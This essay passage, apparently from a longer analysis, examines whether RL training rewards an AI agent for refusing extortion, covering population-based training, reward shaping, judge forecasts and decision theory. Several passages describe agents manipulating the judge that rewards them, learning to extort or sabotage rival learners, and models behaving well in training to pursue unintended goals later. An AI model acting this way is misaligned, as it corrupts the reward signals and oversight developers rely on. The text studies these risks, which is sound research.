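He was less sure what happens when the agent doesn't know which kind of day it is. On average, this uncertainty doesn't reinforce giving. When an agent that expects about 5 receives 10, training might strongly reinforce whatever it did, including giving. But today's choice is a fresh random draw from the agent's policy, so the agent is no more likely to give on a good day than on a bad one. The surplus sometimes reinforces giving and sometimes taking, and the two effects cancel on average, just as subtracting a baseline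 leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. This leaves only the 1 to affect that direction.

Selection outside the episode can change which behavior training favors. Carlsmith describes 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning as they go. The developer then keeps the agent that does best in the final game. An agent that could give up reward in earlier games to do better in the last one would have an advantage. However, Carlsmith thinks such outer loops may put much less pressure on a model than gradient descent does. He thinks "grad student descent", in which researchers try out learning algorithms and keep whichever works best, is too weak to matter much.

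One reader objected that the concept of an incentivized episode is confused. The reader thought Carlsmith's definition rules out pressures from beyond the episode, when he could claim at most that they are rare.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this kind of situation in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is the agent itself one step earlier. Its reward depends on its previous action, which it cannot see.

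| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected one step ago | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated one step ago | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0.

Refusing a threat has the same structure. The agent accepts a loss now, its later self benefits, and the other choice looks better at every step. If each step is an episode, cooperating is worthwhile when the boundary discount is above 0.5, while refusing in the worked example requires a discount above 0.79. Krueger and colleagues set the discount to 0, so the return included none of the later benefit.

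They wanted the agent to ignore its influence on its future situation, because they worried about systems that improve their scores by changing their own inputs, such as a news recommender that drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. An agent that mostly cooperated therefore failed their test. For someone who wants training to credit refusals, a failure would be encouraging.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" calls an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour however long it trained. In these terms, ordinary training leaves the incentive to deter threats present but hidden. Changing the learning algorithm can reveal it without changing the rewards.

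The agent's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting, and a basic policy gradient method adjusted that number. Agents trained this way almost always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it ranks the learners, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In this test, it ranked them by their reward on the last step of the interval. Many of the learners now cooperated, although each still learned with a discount of 0.

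Cooperation needed a large population and a short interval. The experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well by cooperating, and a shorter interval gives the procedure more chances to copy it.

A second test used prediction instead of reinforcement learning. A model had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so its best guess for each was zero. But if its guess for the second number was above 0.5, the first number would be zero on the next step. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but makes the next prediction easier. Models trained in the ordinary way kept guessing zero, while population-based training often produced models that accepted a larger error on the current step to make the next one easier.

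### Why ranking agents can reward cooperation

Population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, when ranking covered no more time than the step-by-step updates. Longer intervals therefore can't be the only explanation, although they do let ranking reflect some effects of a learner's earlier actions that the step-by-step updates ignore.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a second mechanism, the correlation between an agent's policy and the situation it is in. An agent that cooperates with probability p probably cooperated on the last step too, if p is high. Its average reward is

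p − 0.5p − 0.5 = (p − 1)/2,

which rises with p. Ranking compares agents that have different values of p, so on average the more cooperative ones score better. The policy gradient compares different actions by a single agent, whose past is the same whichever action it takes.

Only the handling term of the gradient shows up within one agent, but the frequency term also shows up across agents, because each agent faces the situations its own policy has produced.

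The appendix to the experiment describes five agents that all cooperate and earn 0, until one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, so the procedure copies it over one of the others. On the next step, the new copy earns 0.5 because the agent it replaced had cooperated, while the original defector earns −0.5. If both keep defecting, they then earn −0.5 each while the cooperators earn 0, and copies of the cooperators replace them within a few steps.

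Krueger and colleagues looked for algorithms that had only one of the two mechanisms. For the longer timescale, they replaced population-based training with a second policy gradient learner, which adjusted the first to maximise its total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

For the correlation, they used Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the reward each action brings. Here each estimate was that action's average reward so far, with no weight on later rewards. The agent chose the action with the higher estimate, except that 10% of the time it chose at random. If it had cooperated on half of all previous steps regardless of its current choice, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so it would defect.

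But the agent tends to repeat itself. During a streak of cooperation, cooperating earns about 0. An occasional defection earns 0.5, which raises the estimate for defecting until the agent switches. Repeated defections then earn −0.5 each, that estimate falls, and the agent goes back to cooperating. In 3 of 5 runs the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time, with its estimates for both actions close to −0.07.

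This result is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs, only 10 agents cooperated most of the time. The researchers also had to give the agent a false memory of earning −0.5 by defecting and start it as though it had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. Once established, however, cooperation lasted through runs of 50,000 steps.

Economists have found similar behaviour between separate learners. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), two Q-learners with no memory of past play cooperated much of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, in cycles, but only if the payoff for joint cooperation was high enough. In simulations in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), cutting the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005 meant that the learners cooperated only in games that rewarded cooperation considerably more. So cooperation depends on technical settings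 as well as on payoffs.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to threats

The correlation that sometimes misleads Q-learning into cooperating would not lead it to refuse threats. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent acts at every step without knowing its situation, so its estimates mix rewards from good and bad situations. A threatened agent can see the threat, so its estimates for that situation are −3 for paying and −10 for refusing, whatever it did in past episodes. The threat-free episodes that result from refusing would enter its estimates only if it chose a rule for responding to threats at the start of every episode, before it knew whether a threat was coming.

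Ranking whole agents avoids this problem because quiet episodes count toward the score. If a developer compared one episode from an agent that always pays with one from an agent that always refuses, each with its own settled record, the refusing agent would do better 76% of the time, equally well 19% and worse 5%.

Meanwhile, the updates within each episode push every agent towards paying. Suppose a single number sets the probability of paying, as in the prisoner's dilemma experiment, and the learning rate is 0.1. On average, an agent that pays 5% of threats would then pay half of them after only about 35 more threats. If its record is good, it would take about 260 episodes to receive those 35 threats. A procedure that ranked agents every few thousand episodes would have no refusing agent left to copy, because they would all have learned to pay.

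Frequent ranking causes a different difficulty when threateners look at the last 100 threats. If the procedure replaces a paying agent with a copy of a refusing one, and outsiders still judge the copy by the paying agent's record, the copy faces threats in 80% of episodes. If it kept refusing, its loss per episode would fall below that of its paying neighbours after about 160 episodes, but its total loss would not fall below theirs until about episode 430, as calculated earlier. A ranking based only on the latest episode, like the one in the experiment, would therefore favour the copy much sooner than a ranking based on all episodes since the copying.

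The copy may not keep refusing for that long. Threats arrive so often that within about 50 episodes it would receive the 35 that turn it into a frequent payer. With a learning rate of 0.01, the change would take about 350 threats, which leaves time for the record to improve and the ranking to take effect. Outer selection can therefore reward refusal only if threateners notice a change of behaviour faster than the inner updates undo it.

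Differences between agents that have nothing to do with threats also weaken the selection. Suppose that these differences give agents' average returns a standard deviation of 10, and that refusing adds 1.9. If refusing agents are rare, each has about a 26% chance of being in the top fifth and a 15% chance of being in the bottom fifth, compared with 20% for a typical agent. The share of refusing agents would grow by roughly a tenth in each round, before allowing for the drift towards paying. This supports Carlsmith's view that outer loops exert weak pressure, although weak pressure in one direction can add up over many rounds.

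*Non-myopia stories*, an essay on how AI systems might come to care about results beyond the current episode, treats engineers' adjustments as a weak form of the same process. It leaves open whether these adjustments involve enough selection to matter. Keeping the best of eight training runs provides only as much selection as three yes-or-no decisions, spread across accuracy, speed, reliability and everything else the developer wants. Resistance to threats would probably have little influence on which run the developer keeps.

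The same essay describes a hypothetical group of 100 AI stamp collectors whose weights a training algorithm updates every 10 days. Every 50 days, an outer loop replaces the worst 50 with copies of the best 50. According to the essay, this selects for collectors that maximise stamps over all days. One reader thought it would instead produce agents that repeat whatever brought in stamps before. Another replied that agents able to plan would outcompete them, because a planner can change course before it suffers a loss. Either kind of agent could refuse threats, but one that refuses from habit may also refuse reasonable demands that resemble threats, or keep refusing after threateners have stopped checking records.

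### When the benefit goes to another learner

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a way to hide the incentive again, called context swapping. Each learner normally stays in its own copy of the environment, so it benefits later from its own cooperation. With context swapping, the learners rotate through the copies after every step. A learner that cooperates gives up 0.5, and the next learner to arrive receives the benefit of 1. Because the procedure ranks learners against one another, cooperating hurts a learner's chances both by lowering its own score and by raising a rival's.

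Context swapping reduced cooperation in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, none of the Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time.

When copies of an agent share a reputation, something much like context swapping happens without anyone planning it. A benefit that all the copies share doesn't affect their ranking, just as in GRPO's comparison of parallel copies. The table applies the worked example to ten agents that encounter threateners equally often.

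| Arrangement | Refusing agent's average loss | Paying agent's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own record | 0.50 | 2.40 |
| Shared record, nine refuse and one pays | 1.25 | 0.38 |
| Shared record, one refuses and nine pay | 7.25 | 2.18 |

With separate records, a ranking favours the refusing agents. With a shared record, it always favours the paying ones, because every agent faces the same threat rate and paying loses less than refusing. The lone payer in the second row faces few threats because the other nine agents refuse. If the procedure copied it, the threat rate would rise for everyone, and the next ranking would favour payers again. Outer selection would push in the same direction as the inner updates.

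In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2026) call benefits from other people's actions "hidden gifts" when the recipient may not know about them. Their example is a neighbour who leaves a parking space free in front of someone's house while that person is out. When a threat never arrives because another copy refused earlier, that is also a hidden gift, and a ranking gives the copy that refused no credit for it.

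Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on what AI systems might learn to want, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, whether or not they belong to the same transcript. Under this definition, a developer could lengthen the episode by giving a single score to all the copies that share a reputation and ranking these groups against one another. A group that refused would then rank above a group that gave in, as long as threateners could tell the groups apart. The developer would need many groups, each with its own reputation.

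GRPO, like context swapping, penalises a learner for helping its rivals. According to the essay, GRPO would also favour an attempt that sabotaged its rivals.

Context swapping made little difference in the most realistic of the three experiments, in which Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in that type of article, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The recommender's only goal was to predict clicks accurately. With population-based training over 20 learners, it became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster. Only learners with an accuracy above 60% caused more change than ordinary ones, so a learner had to be fairly capable to benefit from influencing its users. The researchers thought context swapping was unsuited to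 cases where the copies of the environment grow apart.

The experiment shows that outer selection can reward a model for changing who turns up, as refusing does by deterring threateners. It also shows that outer selection can reward such changes whether or not they are welcome. A company that ranked customer service agents by average return might favour those that deterred extortionists, but it might equally favour those that discouraged customers with complicated problems.

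### Outer selection in the training of language models

Population-based training is well established for game-playing programs, but developers have used it little in the later stages of training language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied it there in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained eight learners in parallel and periodically scored each on a validation set. When a learner fell slightly behind, they changed its settings at random, and when one fell far behind, they replaced its weights with those of a stronger learner. On four sets of reasoning and tool-use tasks, these learners did better than eight independent ones with the same computing power.

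This outer loop would not credit a refusal, because its validation sets were fixed, as training prompts usually are. One contained 229 puzzles and another 55 everyday tasks of the kind an assistant might do in a person's apps. If a fixed set included threats, learners that gave in would score better, and the procedure would copy them. Like a longer return, the validation stage could credit a refusal only if the threateners responded to each learner's own record.

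Large populations of language models are at least becoming practical. In *PopuLoRA* (2026), many learners share one frozen model, and each has its own adjustable weights, which take up tens of megabytes compared with tens of gigabytes for the model. One group of learners writes problems and another solves them. A developer could try the same arrangement with threateners and targets.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test in 2025 or 2026 of whether ordinary language-model training gives a model an unintended incentive to sacrifice one episode for another. Lin and colleagues created that incentive deliberately by training over several episodes. The evidence that outer selection can create it by accident therefore still comes from agents with a single adjustable number and from a small simulated news site.

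Such an incentive may have few ways to arise in current training. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, an essay about AI systems that want reward, notes that episodes in the usual training on automatically checkable tasks do not affect one another. It predicts that this will change as developers train models to work together, for example on a shared codebase. Developers would probably reward each model for its own part of the work, so a model that helped another would lose reward. If so, more contact between episodes would teach models not to make sacrifices for one another.

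The essay also suggests that models may begin reinforcement learning with a broad idea of themselves, because human writing refers to an AI by a single name and some developers train their models to have a consistent character. A model that thinks of all its copies as itself might refuse a threat for their sake without any credit from training. The habit would probably survive only if training included few threats, because each one would push the model towards paying.

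Developers also select among finished models. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as one of several processes that favour some behaviours over others, and points out that companies test a model before release and change its training if they dislike the results. Whether this helps models that refuse depends on the test. A company that measures losses on a fixed list of threats will prefer a model that pays, while one that looks at several months of accounts from real use might prefer a model that refuses.

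Selection may also continue after release. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that AI motivations will keep changing during deployment as systems gain memory, communicate with other instances and go on learning. Deployment is also when real threateners can respond. If copies of an agent shared a memory, they could all learn from a note that threats had stopped after a series of refusals, without any update to the model's weights. But a copy that paid a threatener might record that paying had settled the matter quickly, without seeing the threats its payment brought to the others.

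## The view that foresight must be put into the reward

Longer returns, different comparisons and outer selection all work only if the benefit of refusing appears somewhere in training. On another view, that benefit will often appear too late or be too weak to teach the agent anything, so someone who can foresee the deterrence has to put its value into the reward. The agent then gets credit for a refusal before the episode ends.

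Christiano did not dispute that this could work, since he accepted that a designer could make an agent vindictive by changing its reward. A designer could even reward an agent for acting as a chosen decision theory recommends, and if that theory recommends refusing threats, the agent would learn to refuse them. It is less clear whether training needs this help, and whether anyone can foresee deterrence well enough to provide it.

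### Matching rewards to actions

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that learning to act is harder than learning to predict. A program that learns to predict can compare each prediction with what happened and correct itself accordingly. A program that learns to act has information only about what followed the action it took. It has no record of which earlier action caused the result, or of what would have happened if it had acted differently, so it cannot determine which way to change. Demski calls this the "gradient gap".

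A learner can link rewards to actions by making an assumption. The usual one is that episodes are self-contained, so the rewards in an episode can be credited to the actions in it. Another is that the same situations keep coming back, so the effects of any action eventually fade and mistakes in assigning credit average out. Without such an assumption, the learner needs a model that predicts consequences. Demski's example is a company that has a bad year. It knows roughly how costs, quality and sales affect profit, so it can work out what to change and ignore losses caused by a recession.

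Demski thinks that even methods labeled "model-free" depend on one of these. Actor-critic methods, for example, train one component to act and another, the critic, to predict total future reward. If the prediction rises after an action, the action was probably good. The critic is still a model of what matters to the learner, even though it doesn't predict what the world will look like.

Episodes with threats are not self-contained, because a refusal in one prevents threats in others. Situations recur if threateners remember only the last response, since the agent can lose a good record and regain it many times, but not if threateners keep a permanent list of those who have paid. A critic could in principle predict the value of a good record, but one that learns from returns ending at the reset won't predict anything beyond it. The remaining option is a model of the threateners, which has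 to come from outside the episode.

One reader replied that the simplest policy gradient method can work without episodes. Whenever a reward arrives, the learner reinforces every action it has taken, with less weight on older actions. The fading weight can express how much the learner cares about distant rewards, and on that reading the method needs no restrictive model. Demski first saw the weight as a crude model in which actions mostly affect the rewards that soon follow, but accepted the method as a plausible counterexample, while suspecting that it still relied on recurring situations.

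This counterexample is much the same as a return with a boundary discount, and it has the same weakness. When threateners look at the last 100 threats, a learner needs well over a thousand long returns to see that a refusal helped. So Demski's argument is a good argument for foresight when the data are too noisy or the agent gets only one chance to establish its record, but it probably doesn't show that foresight is always necessary.

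The essay raises evolution as a counterexample, since reproductive success corrects a species without any model. Developers cannot simply copy this, because they have to decide which agents to keep, which requires a standard from somewhere else.

### Three ways to pay for a refusal

The developer has to decide how much a refusal is worth. Suppose again that threateners remember only the last response, and that the boundary discount is 0.9. Refusing every threat then prevents later losses worth 17.1, as before, but brings an immediate loss of 7.

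The figure of 17.1 compares two whole policies. A single refusal is worth less, and its value depends on what the agent does afterwards.

| Comparison | Later savings | Savings minus the 7 lost now |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every threat from now on, instead of paying every one | 17.1 | 10.1 |
| Refuse this threat and pay all later ones, instead of paying every one | 14.0 | 7.0 |
| Refuse every threat, instead of paying this one and refusing all later ones | 8.2 | 1.2 |

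The last figure is low because an agent that normally refuses can quickly restore its good record after one payment. It only has to refuse the next threat, which arrives about 1.25 episodes later on average. All three figures are above 7, so refusing is the better choice under each. But a developer who uses 17.1 as the value of each refusal overstates what one more refusal adds for an agent that already refuses.

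The simplest signal is a fixed bonus for every refusal. Paying scores 7 more than refusing within the episode, so any bonus above 7 makes refusing the better choice. But if the bonus is too large, the agent does better when it is threatened. With a bonus of 17.1, refusing a threat scores −10 + 17.1 = +7.1, while an episode without a threat scores 0, so an agent that could provoke threats would learn to do so. A bonus between 7 and 10 avoids this problem. A penalty of 17.1 for paying also avoids it, while creating the same gap between paying and refusing as the 17.1 bonus.

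The developer could instead add an end-of-episode value for the reputation that the agent leaves behind. In the example, this value is the expected discounted loss over all later episodes, which is 5 for an agent with a good record that goes on refusing. For an agent that has just paid but refuses from then on, it is about 14.15. The score for an episode becomes

return + 0.9 × (value of the record at the end).

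Refusing a threat then scores −10 − 4.5 = −14.5, and paying scores −3 − 12.73 = −15.73, so refusing scores higher by about 1.2. Episodes without a threat still score higher than episodes with one, whatever the agent's record, so the agent has no reason to seek out threats.

The third signal is a judge's forecast. A person or another AI model reads what the agent did, estimates its long-run effects, and adds the estimate to the reward. Carlsmith discusses this method for a company that wants a model to maximise profit over the next year. Training on many year-long episodes would take too long, so the developer could reward short-term behaviour that seems to be leading to long-term profit. A judge can also vary the reward with the circumstances, giving a high value to refusing an extortionist who shares information with others and almost none to refusing one whom nobody will hear from again.

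*MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing AI agents from cheating over many steps, describes a training method that puts foresight into the reward. The agent optimises only the reward for its current step, which combines the ordinary immediate reward with an overseer's estimate of how much the action improved future prospects. The agent can therefore learn far-sighted behaviour without training on distant outcomes. It has no incentive to learn an obscure plan that brings a reward ten steps later, because it would get no credit for that reward.

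The best argument for putting foresight into the reward is probably that a judge can approve of refusing extortion while disapproving of committing it. Agents with longer returns, by contrast, learned to influence other learners in general, which included extorting them.

Rewarding the refuser directly also avoids the problem with parallel copies. In the earlier example, three copies paid and one refused, and a benefit shared by all four canceled out when their rewards were compared. If the refuser alone gets a bonus of 17.1, its reward is 7.1 and the group average is about −0.5. Relative to that average, the refusal scores about +7.6 and each payment about −2.5.

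### What the shaping theorem rules out

Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and it can go badly wrong. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting the reward on every lap. An agent that provokes threats in order to refuse them would be making the same kind of mistake.

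Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that cannot cause this. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential. Whenever the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If potential rises towards the goal, a step forward earns a bonus and a step back loses about as much, so riding in circles gains nothing. By the theorem, a policy is best with the extra rewards if and only if it is best without them.

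The proof adds up the extra rewards along a whole episode. Each situation's potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves, and the two cancel. After N steps only the ends remain:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(last situation) − Φ(first situation).

The agent cannot affect the first situation, so that term is the same for every policy. In a task that never ends, γᴺ shrinks to zero and the other term vanishes. But episodes do end, and the agent's actions can affect where they end.

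*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With any discount factor above about 0.1, the agent learns to prefer the ending with no reward. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, even if it ends only because time has run out.

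This rule removes any credit for deterrence. Suppose a developer raises the potential by 9 when the agent refuses a threat. The agent gains 9 at that moment and loses 9 when the episode ends and the potential returns to zero, so refusing still returns −10 and paying returns −3. If the potential stayed at 9 when the episode ended, refusing would return −1 and become the better choice, but the developer would have broken the rule. Safe shaping cannot make refusal the better choice because it cannot change which policy is best within the episode.

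Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for simple learners that keep a table of value estimates, potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as starting with different estimates. Safe shaping therefore amounts to starting the agent with a higher estimate of the value of refusing. Experience within the episode then corrects that estimate, and the agent learns to pay.

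A head start can still matter in games with several stable outcomes, since it may affect which one the players reach. In *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman tried shaping in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and described their experiments as preliminary.

According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the theorem shows that only potential-based shaping is safe in every environment, though people sometimes read it as saying that all useful shaping must use potentials. Researchers have since found other forms that are safe under extra assumptions, mainly for bonuses that encourage curiosity. One subtracts every bonus by the end of the episode. Another adjusts the bonus so that any action that was worse under the original reward stays worse. Applying either method to a refusal bonus would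 cancel it.

If the developer's objective is the score for a single episode, adding an end-of-episode value replaces that objective with a different one. If the objective is performance over a long series of episodes, an accurate value corrects a score that was cut off too early. Klassen notes that setting each situation's potential to the best total reward obtainable from there makes learning easy. In the example, this gives refusing a shaped reward of 0 and paying one of about −1.2, so an agent that looks no further than its current decision would refuse. The same extra reward leaves the best policy for the series unchanged but reverses the best policy for a single episode.

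This suggests combining the reputation value with a longer return. Adding the value at the end of a long series of episodes removes the agent's incentive to start paying in the last few, and errors in the value matter less than they would after a single episode. With a boundary discount of 0.9, the value has a weight of 0.9 after one episode and about 0.12 after 20.

### Training in a wrong forecast

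Suppose the developer expects deterrence but the threateners never look at records, so 80% of episodes contain a threat whatever the agent does. With a bonus of 17.1, the agent still learns to refuse. It loses 8 per episode, whereas paying would lose 2.4, and training never corrects this because the bonus outweighs the loss in every score. An agent with a longer return would eventually learn that refusing does not reduce threats.

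However, ordinary training also relies on a forecast, that refusals have no later benefit. If threateners respond as in the worked example, failing to reward refusals loses 1.9 per episode. If they ignore records and keep threatening in 80% of episodes, rewarding refusals loses 5.6 per episode. If these are the only two possibilities, rewarding refusals has the lower expected loss when the developer is at least 75% confident that refusals deter threats.

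That threshold depends on how common threats would be without deterrence. If threateners who ignore records would threaten the agent in only 5% of episodes, the agent loses 0.35 per episode by refusing them unnecessarily, and a confidence of 16% is enough. So a company that expects few threats loses little if it is wrong about deterrence, while a company under constant attack needs good evidence before it sets a bonus.

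An agent with a trained habit of refusing does not reconsider each threat on its merits. This stubbornness does more harm when the forecast is wrong, but it can also deter threats, because threateners who know about it have less reason to try. Schelling's threateners gained power by making it impossible for themselves to back down, and a target can gain in the same way. The habit is worth having if the forecast is right, and a developer can retrain the agent with a smaller bonus if later evidence contradicts the forecast.

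Revising the forecast during training can distort the reward. Bahrpeyma explains that potentials may change over time without affecting the best policy over a long series, provided that each step uses the potential in force when the agent left one situation and the potential in force when it arrived at the next. If a developer replays old episodes and updates only one of the two, the terms no longer cancel, and the agent gets credit or blame for the revision itself.

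### Fair demands and threateners who cannot be deterred

A flat bonus rewards any refusal. Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for 3 and will stop deliveries if the agent doesn't pay, which would cost the company 10. This is a warning in Schelling's sense, because the supplier would stop deliveries to any customer who didn't pay. But the numbers are the same as for the threat in the worked example, so with the bonus the agent would refuse the invoice and lose 7 more than it had to. It would also turn down any good offer worth less than 17.1.

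A developer could give the bonus only for refusing threats, but someone would then have to recognise them. The test from the discussion of Christiano's post, whether a reputation for paying leaves you better or worse off, suits the reputation value. A record of paying suppliers should raise that value because it leads to more useful offers, and a record of paying extortionists should lower it. A developer who kept the two records separate would not need to give the agent a general dislike of paying. The difficulty would remain in cases that nobody can classify, such as Christiano's smear campaign that looks like customer complaints. The agent would get no bonus for resisting it, since nobody would know it was a threat.

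Some real threats are also not worth refusing, such as those from the few threateners in the worked example who ignore the agent's record. If the agent could identify them with certainty and pay only them, it would lose 0.15 per episode instead of 0.5. But if it paid anyone who seemed impossible to deter, every other threatener would have a reason to seem that way. The saving of 0.35 is small compared with the 1.9 at stake, so in this example refusing all threats is safer unless indifference to the agent's record is very hard to fake.

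Two agents that both place a high value on their reputations can also harm each other. Grześ describes a two-player game with rewards of 10, 9 or −10, depending on the players' choices. If the developer gives the −10 outcome a large enough potential at the end of the game, both players learn to go there, even though they would not have stayed there in the original game. Similarly, an exaggerated reputation value could lead two companies' agents to hold out against each other in an ordinary dispute until both lost heavily.

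### Pleasing the judge

A judge's forecast avoids some of these problems because it can take the circumstances into account. But the agent's reward then depends on what the judge believes, which the agent can influence. It might describe an ordinary complaint as blackmail, or write refusals that seem likely to deter other extortionists, whether or not any will read them.

Carlsmith raises this risk for any attempt to train long-term aims with short episodes, since the model may learn to optimise the assessment instead of the result. He compares this to an employee's performance reviews. If the supervisor is good at predicting what will lead to profit and is hard to manipulate, the employee does best by pursuing profit without thinking about the supervisor. With a weaker supervisor, the employee does better by spending some time on appearances.

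Even an honest judge may miss important consequences. Carlsmith gives the example of a judge who can tell that a model's behaviour will probably make a company successful in three years, but not whether it will also harm other people. A reward based on the real results would distinguish harmful success from harmless success, while a reward based on the judge's forecast would be the same for both. A judge who rewards refusals might likewise be unable to tell whether an agent is learning to protect the company from extortion, to win every dispute, or to preserve its own influence. Carlsmith worries that failing to make such distinctions could produce a model with long-term goals that nobody intended, which might then behave well in training to pursue them later.

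The essay on the gradient gap raises a related theoretical concern. If one part of a system predicts consequences and another part learns how to act from those predictions, the acting part must not be able to tamper with the predicting part. Demski recalls an early AI design from the 1970s in which small rules gave one another credit for useful work. Some rules earned credit by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves. An agent that learns to write persuasive refusals would earn credit in much the same way.

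*MONA* answers that a judge who rewards single steps has an easier problem than one who has to detect cheating spread over many steps. An agent can mislead the judge only in the response the judge is reading, which makes the deception easier to find but doesn't prevent it.

*RLHS* (2025), a paper on training chatbots that give advice, proposes showing the judge a simulated outcome so that the judge doesn't have to predict it. Developers often ask users to rate a conversation when it ends, before the users have seen the results of the advice, and this rewards a chatbot for making users optimistic. With "hindsight simulation", the developer simulates what happens after the user follows the advice, and the judge sees this before giving a rating. For threats, the developer would simulate several months of business after a refusal and after a payment, and the judge would rate the results. The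 agent could no longer gain by exaggerating the deterrent effect of a refusal, but the quality of the ratings would depend on how realistic the simulated threateners were.

A developer also needs a way to test the judge's forecasts. Zhang classes judges and critics as stand-ins that predict success, unless somebody checks them against what happens when a run continues or when an experimenter changes the action. Reading transcripts may not be enough. In one of Zhang's proofs, a hidden coin flip determines the agent's action and the reward is always 1. The records would be the same whether the action helped or did harm, so reading them can't show even whether the credit should be positive or negative. A similar problem could arise if an agent refused only threateners who kept records and paid all the others, because the judge would never see the results of paying the record-keepers or refusing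 the others. The developer would have to make the agent do the opposite in some cases and follow the results past the reset.

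## Whether threateners respond to past behaviour or to the policy itself

Suppose two extortionists are considering whether to threaten the same company. One has a list of how the company's agent answered earlier threats. The other has a copy of the agent, or the developer's guidelines for its behaviour, and works out what it would do if threatened. Both will avoid an agent that refuses, but only the one with the list learns anything from a particular refusal.

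If threateners respond to an agent's past behaviour, a return measured over a long enough horizon will include the benefit of a refusal. If they predict its policy instead, their prediction determines the threat rate before the episode begins. An agent that refuses 95% of threats then faces few of them, and it would face just as few if it happened to give in to a particular threat, because the benefit comes from its probability of refusing and not from any single refusal.

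### Threats that depend on a prediction

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a blackmailer who has written a program that would publish a secret, costing her and her target $1 million each. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 within 24 hours can stop it. She does not want to expose herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay.

A target who has received the blackmailer's letter must either pay $1,000 or lose $1 million. Causal decision theory recommends paying, because refusing cannot undo the letter. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one should expect after learning one had done it, also recommends paying. The paper's own theory judges each answer by what would happen if the agent's decision procedure gave it everywhere, including in the blackmailer's prediction. An agent whose procedure is to refuse would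 rarely receive a letter. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. The theory recommends paying only if her error rate is above 0.1%.

A developer does not have to settle whether it makes sense to refuse while holding the letter, which strikes many people as odd. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a similar case in which a blackmailer has read the source code of an AI that trades shares. Soares and Fallenstein point out that causal decision theory recommends paying once the threat has arrived, but also recommends building agents that refuse, because the builder acts before the blackmailer reads the code and so influences what the blackmailer does. A developer is in the builder's position, but ordinary training scores the choice the agent makes after the threat has arrived.

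In the worked example, suppose threateners ignore the agent's past behaviour and threaten it whenever they predict that it will pay. If their predictions are right with probability α, an agent that always pays loses 3α per episode on average, and one that always refuses loses 10(1 − α). Refusing is better when α is above 10/13, or about 0.77.

### Why ordinary updates resemble causal decision theory

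In Newcomb's problem, the standard puzzle about predictors, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to also take a second box that visibly holds $1,000. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, because your choice cannot change what is in the closed box. But people who take only the closed box tend to leave richer.

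When threateners predict the policy, the threat rate corresponds to the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and the 7 that an agent saves by paying corresponds to the visible $1,000. An ordinary update compares paying with refusing at the same threat rate, so it counts the 7 but not the policy's effect on the threat rate. Carlsmith noticed this resemblance to causal decision theory in his example of daily episodes.

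*Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that a learner that repeats the actions that were followed by high rewards in similar problems ends up with evidential decision theory, and so takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Such a learner would still pay threateners, as a Q-learner would, because it sees the threat before it responds.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) suggests another route, in which a policy gradient method could credit each action with the reward from the whole episode, including rewards that came before the action. According to the paper, this would teach a form of "updateless" behaviour, in which the agent follows the policy that looked best before it had observed anything.

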